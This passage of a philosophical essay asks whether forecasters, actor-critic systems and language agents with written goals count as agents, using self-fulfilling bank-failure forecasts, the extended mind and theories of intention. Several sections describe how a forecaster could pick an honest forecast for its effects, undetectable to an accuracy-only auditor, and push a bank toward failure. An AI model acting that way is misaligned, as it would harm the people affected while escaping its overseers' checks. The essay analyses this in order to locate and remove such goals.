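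The tweet experiment would be easy to extend. If the judge preferred calm tweets, a system that was adapting to its readers should write calmer ones over time. If a coin toss replaced the judge, the system would have nothing to adapt to, so any remaining trend would have to come from the prompt and the model's tendencies. Researchers could also tell some agents that others can read their store and tell the rest that nobody else can. If the first group saved more notes, those agents would be writing at least partly for the effect on others, which the experiment with private stores could not detect.

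## Is the agent the predictor, or the predictor together with its surroundings?

In the C compiler project, the shared repository held the history, and Carlini's prompt and tests supplied the goal. It seems natural to call the whole arrangement an agent, but it is less clear whether the model inside it is one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a question about the unit of analysis, because an ability that a model lacks by itself may appear once developers add other software. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well with added steps for reasoning and checking.

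We can draw the agent's boundary around the bank forecaster alone, around the forecaster and its readers, or wherever best suits our purpose.

### The forecaster alone

On the component view, a predictor is an agent only if it chooses its outputs for their effects. How readers use those outputs doesn't affect whether the predictor is an agent.

A good defence of this view comes from a 2025 forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier paper on the Scientist AI by Bengio and colleagues. One participant said that acting on the system's advice in any way makes it an agent. Another replied that powerful agents are worrying because they produce whatever outputs will cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. Such an agent has to change its outputs to get the same result when people respond differently. An oracle's answers depend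 only on what is true, so a different response leads to a different outcome.

The contrast also holds for self-fulfilling predictions, which the reply left out and where the truth depends on how people respond. For the banks that fail with probability 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the forecast, the honest forecast is 40%, and 40% of the banks fail. If depositors become half as sensitive to the forecast, the probability becomes 0.2 + 0.25p, and both the honest forecast and the failure rate fall to about 27%. A forecaster that aimed to keep the failure rate at 40% would have to raise its forecast to 80%. Both forecasts change, but only the second compensates for the depositors' reduced sensitivity.

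A critic in the same discussion described a system that only grades chess moves. If software plays the highest-graded move, the result is a chess player, even though the grader hasn't changed. A defender of the component view can answer that the grader still isn't the agent. That seems right, but anyone who wants to know what the assembled system will do also has to examine the software that uses the grades.

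### The forecaster and its surroundings

Another participant asked whether "the model + the way it is used" could be an agent even if neither was an agent on its own. Kenton and colleagues' analysis of a learning system with two components, an actor and a critic, suggests that it can, at least with respect to outcomes in the world. The critic's only objective is accuracy, and the actor takes whichever action the critic rates highest. An investigator who treats the critic as the only agent will conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues call this a mistake, because the actor and critic together do pursue reward.

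*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the best-known argument for counting the surroundings as part of the agent. It argues that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens outside. For example, players of the computer game Tetris often rotate a falling block on the screen to see whether it will fit. This takes about 300 milliseconds, compared with about 1,000 to imagine the rotation.

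Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he hears about an exhibition, he reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. His counterpart Inga remembers the address. They hold that both believed the museum was on 53rd Street before Otto checked his notebook or Inga recalled the address. If Otto had a physical double whose notebook said 51st Street, the double would walk to 51st Street, so the difference between their beliefs is in the notebooks.

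Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily access the information, he accepts it automatically, and he endorsed it when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the last is necessary. The bank's reserves have the first three, since the forecaster receives the figure every morning and uses it without question. On this view, the reserves could count as part of the forecaster's memory, although they are a poor record of what it forecast.

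Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, mock this reasoning with a riddle about a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call it the coupling-constitution fallacy to infer that one thing is part of another because the two are coupled. A nerve is coupled to the muscle it controls but is not part of it. They argue that showing a notebook is part of a mind requires an account of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognitive states must have meaning that, unlike the meaning of written words, doesn't come from social convention. Piredda (2017) names the fallacy and the lack of such an account as two of the main criticisms of the extended mind.

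The usual reply is that the argument about Otto relies on more than his connection to his notebook. The notebook counts because its entries guide what he does, as Inga's memories guide her. Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy. But they think it leaves open when cognition spreads across a system, and answer that it does so only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what its symbols mean.

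The reply works fairly well for Otto. It does much less to show that the bank's loop has a goal, because Otto's notebook contains the address and not his wish to see the exhibition. At most, the argument shows that the forecaster and the bank together remember something. The depositors have goals, but each wants their own money back, and none is trying to make 40% of the banks fail.

Some language-model systems also have goals in their files. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents that combine a language model with files of beliefs, desires, plans and observations, and compares the model to the cerebral cortex. In OpenClaw, an agent framework that *Autoreflection* (2026) examines, one file wakes the agent on a schedule and another loads its character each time. The framework can run on any language model, so a user could replace the model and keep the written goal, or keep the model and rewrite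 the goal. However, according to *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), stored information can constrain the next action only if the scaffold puts it into the model's context. The goal therefore depends on the file, the code that loads it and a model able to act on it, so it makes sense to call the whole arrangement the agent.

### A choice of description

On the descriptive view, no single boundary is correct. Abel and colleagues repeat the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. We may count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Goals are just as flexible. We can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C as having the goal of doing so, and any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for every outcome. We therefore need some standard for which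 goals are meaningful, such as Dennett's test of whether talk of the goal improves prediction.

This view explains how people can agree on every fact about a forecaster and still disagree about whether it is an agent. It also lets them use different boundaries for different purposes. A bank supervisor trying to predict next year's failures may treat the forecaster and the depositors as one system, while an engineer looking for a fault examines only the forecaster.

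Agency need not be a matter of convenience on this view, because some descriptions are better than others, especially when circumstances change. Abel and colleagues note that behaviour doesn't show what reward a system pursues unless somebody intervenes. A description that also predicts what will happen under a new scoring rule is more useful than one that fits only past forecasts, so defenders of the descriptive view have good reason to run much the same experiments as defenders of the component view.

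### Is picking a self-fulfilling forecast a decision?

The event discussed earlier has a 2% chance after a forecast below 50% and a 70% chance otherwise. Both numbers are self-fulfilling as forecasts, so evidence about the event can't determine which one to publish.

The philosopher J. David Velleman holds that people are in a similar position when they form intentions. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that, on this view, an intention is a person's belief that they will do something because they hold that belief. If someone expects to have soup for lunch and has it because of that expectation, she was right, but she would have been equally right to expect a sandwich, because she would then have had one.

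Not every self-fulfilling belief is an intention. An insomniac may lie awake because he believes he won't sleep, but he doesn't intend to stay awake. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention* uses this case to explain why Velleman adds two conditions. The expectation must be motivated by a desire for it to come true, and it must represent itself as both self-fulfilling and motivated by that desire.

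A forecaster that retraining has led to predict 70% is like the insomniac, in that its forecast makes itself true but nothing favoured the forecast for that reason. A forecaster that chooses its forecast by modelling what each option would bring about comes closer to having an intention. Whether it actually has one depends on whether a score can take the place of a desire.

One objection to Velleman's account is that a self-fulfilling expectation has no evidence in its favour until the person has formed it, so evidence can't have led the person to form it. Philip Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, argues that intending to do something always involves believing that one will do it, but that this belief is no part of the intention.

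In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes predicting from deciding by the reasons that bear on each. A tennis player predicting whether she will lose considers evidence, such as her opponent's skill. If she is deciding whether to lose, she considers reasons to lose.

In another of Hieronymi's examples, neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her that they will make her decide to take a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, but predicting that she will decide to walk isn't enough for her to walk intentionally. She still has to decide to, on the basis of something that seems to her to count in favour of walking.

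On this view, the choice between the two forecasts is a decision, or at least works like one, if the number is chosen because it leads to a lower loss or a safer bank. If the starting point of retraining or a coin toss determines the number, there is a selection but no decision. A choice can be a decision even if an engineer could predict the output of the search. Hieronymi argues that someone can be certain that she will accept a job and still have to decide to accept it.

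The people who publish the forecast may face a decision even if the forecaster doesn't. Suppose an editor knows that a forecast of 2% and a forecast of 70% would each come true if printed, prints 70%, and says that the newspaper merely reported the evidence. This resembles what Hieronymi, following Sartre, calls bad faith, in which a person pretends that a prediction has settled something that depends on their own decision.

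### Choice as selection among beliefs

Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and several other researchers have developed fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), in which every choice is of this kind. Demski set it out in 2023. The agent starts with a function b, which takes any set of probabilities the agent could adopt and returns the probabilities that would then hold. The agent must adopt a fixed point of b, so that its beliefs are accurate once it holds them. If there are several fixed points, it adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

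The theory needs no separate category of actions. If a robot's motor runs whenever the robot assigns a high probability to the motor running, the robot can move by coming to believe that the motor will run. The motor is then a part of the world that responds to the agent's probabilities. By the same standard, depositors who act on a forecast play the motor's role for the forecaster.

Suppose a FixDT forecaster publishes the probability that a bank will fail, and can predict how people will react to the forecast. It will publish 2% if its utility favours the bank's survival and 70% if its utility favours failure. Both forecasts are honest, so an auditor who checked only their accuracy could not tell which utility the forecaster had.

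Demski doubts that such an agent could reliably learn what it controls. Suppose it gives 10% weight to the correct account of how people react and 90% to a mistaken account in which the true probability is always halfway between the forecast and 70%. The weighted average of the two accounts has only one fixed point, 70%. The agent publishes 70%, and the event happens 70% of the time, as both accounts predicted. The weights therefore stay the same, and the agent never learns that a forecast of 2% would also have been accurate.

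A good fixed point may also be unstable. In one of Demski's examples, a news network forecasts bank runs honestly and, when several forecasts would be accurate, picks the one that leads to the fewest runs. But there are about 5% more runs than it forecasts, so each correction raises the next forecast, and the forecasts drift upward even though the network aims for fewer runs. The network could report 10% less than its honest estimate, but viewers might learn to add the 10% back.

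### Two forecasters with the same output

Suppose two forecasters publish 2% every morning for the event with two fixed points. Developers produced the first by retraining a forecaster that started at 40%. The second searches for the forecast with the lowest expected squared loss, taking into account its own effect on the event. Both are stateless and honest, and their readers behave identically. Someone who watched only the forecasts and the bank could not tell them apart.

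A change to the scoring rule makes the two forecasters give different predictions. Suppose the developers keep squared error but subtract one point from the loss whenever the event happens. The rule is still strictly proper, because a forecaster with no influence over the event can't affect whether the point is subtracted. Retraining takes the outcomes as given, so the first forecaster stays at 2%. The second forecaster's expected loss is now about −0.0004 at 2% and −0.49 at 70%, so it switches to 70%. If the event is a bank's failure, subtracting that one point is enough to make the second forecaster push the bank toward failing.

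Starting the training from a different point, by contrast, could change only the first forecaster's answer. Velleman's condition about desire, Hieronymi's question about reasons and the causal test of agency all distinguish a forecast that happens to fulfil itself from one selected for its effects. On the whole-loop view, both arrangements have the same memory, but only the second contains a part that could give the loop a goal.

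The practical difference is in where to look for the goal and what to change to remove it.

| System | Where the goal is | What would remove it | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained forecaster | Nowhere, as far as the event is concerned | Nothing to remove | – |
| Searching forecaster | The search and the score it uses | Scoring forecasts with outcomes taken as given | Deleting its past forecasts |
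| Critic and actor | The rule that picks the highest predicted reward | Replacing that rule | Making the critic more accurate |
| Language agent with a written goal | The file, once the scaffold loads it | Rewriting the file or not loading it | Replacing the model with a similar one |
| Newspaper that keeps the forecaster with the fewest bank failures | The newspaper's choice | Choosing without regard to what followed the forecasts | Freezing each forecaster's weights during the trial |

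The entries for the last two systems cover only cases where training hasn't also put a goal into the weights. If it has, removing the file or changing the newspaper's policy would leave that goal in place.

The retrained forecaster may still need fixing. If it had settled at 70%, its forecasts would be causing banks to fail, but an engineer who searched its weights for a wish to harm banks would not find one. The remedy would be to restart the training from a lower forecast, or to give depositors less reason to run, for example by insuring their deposits.
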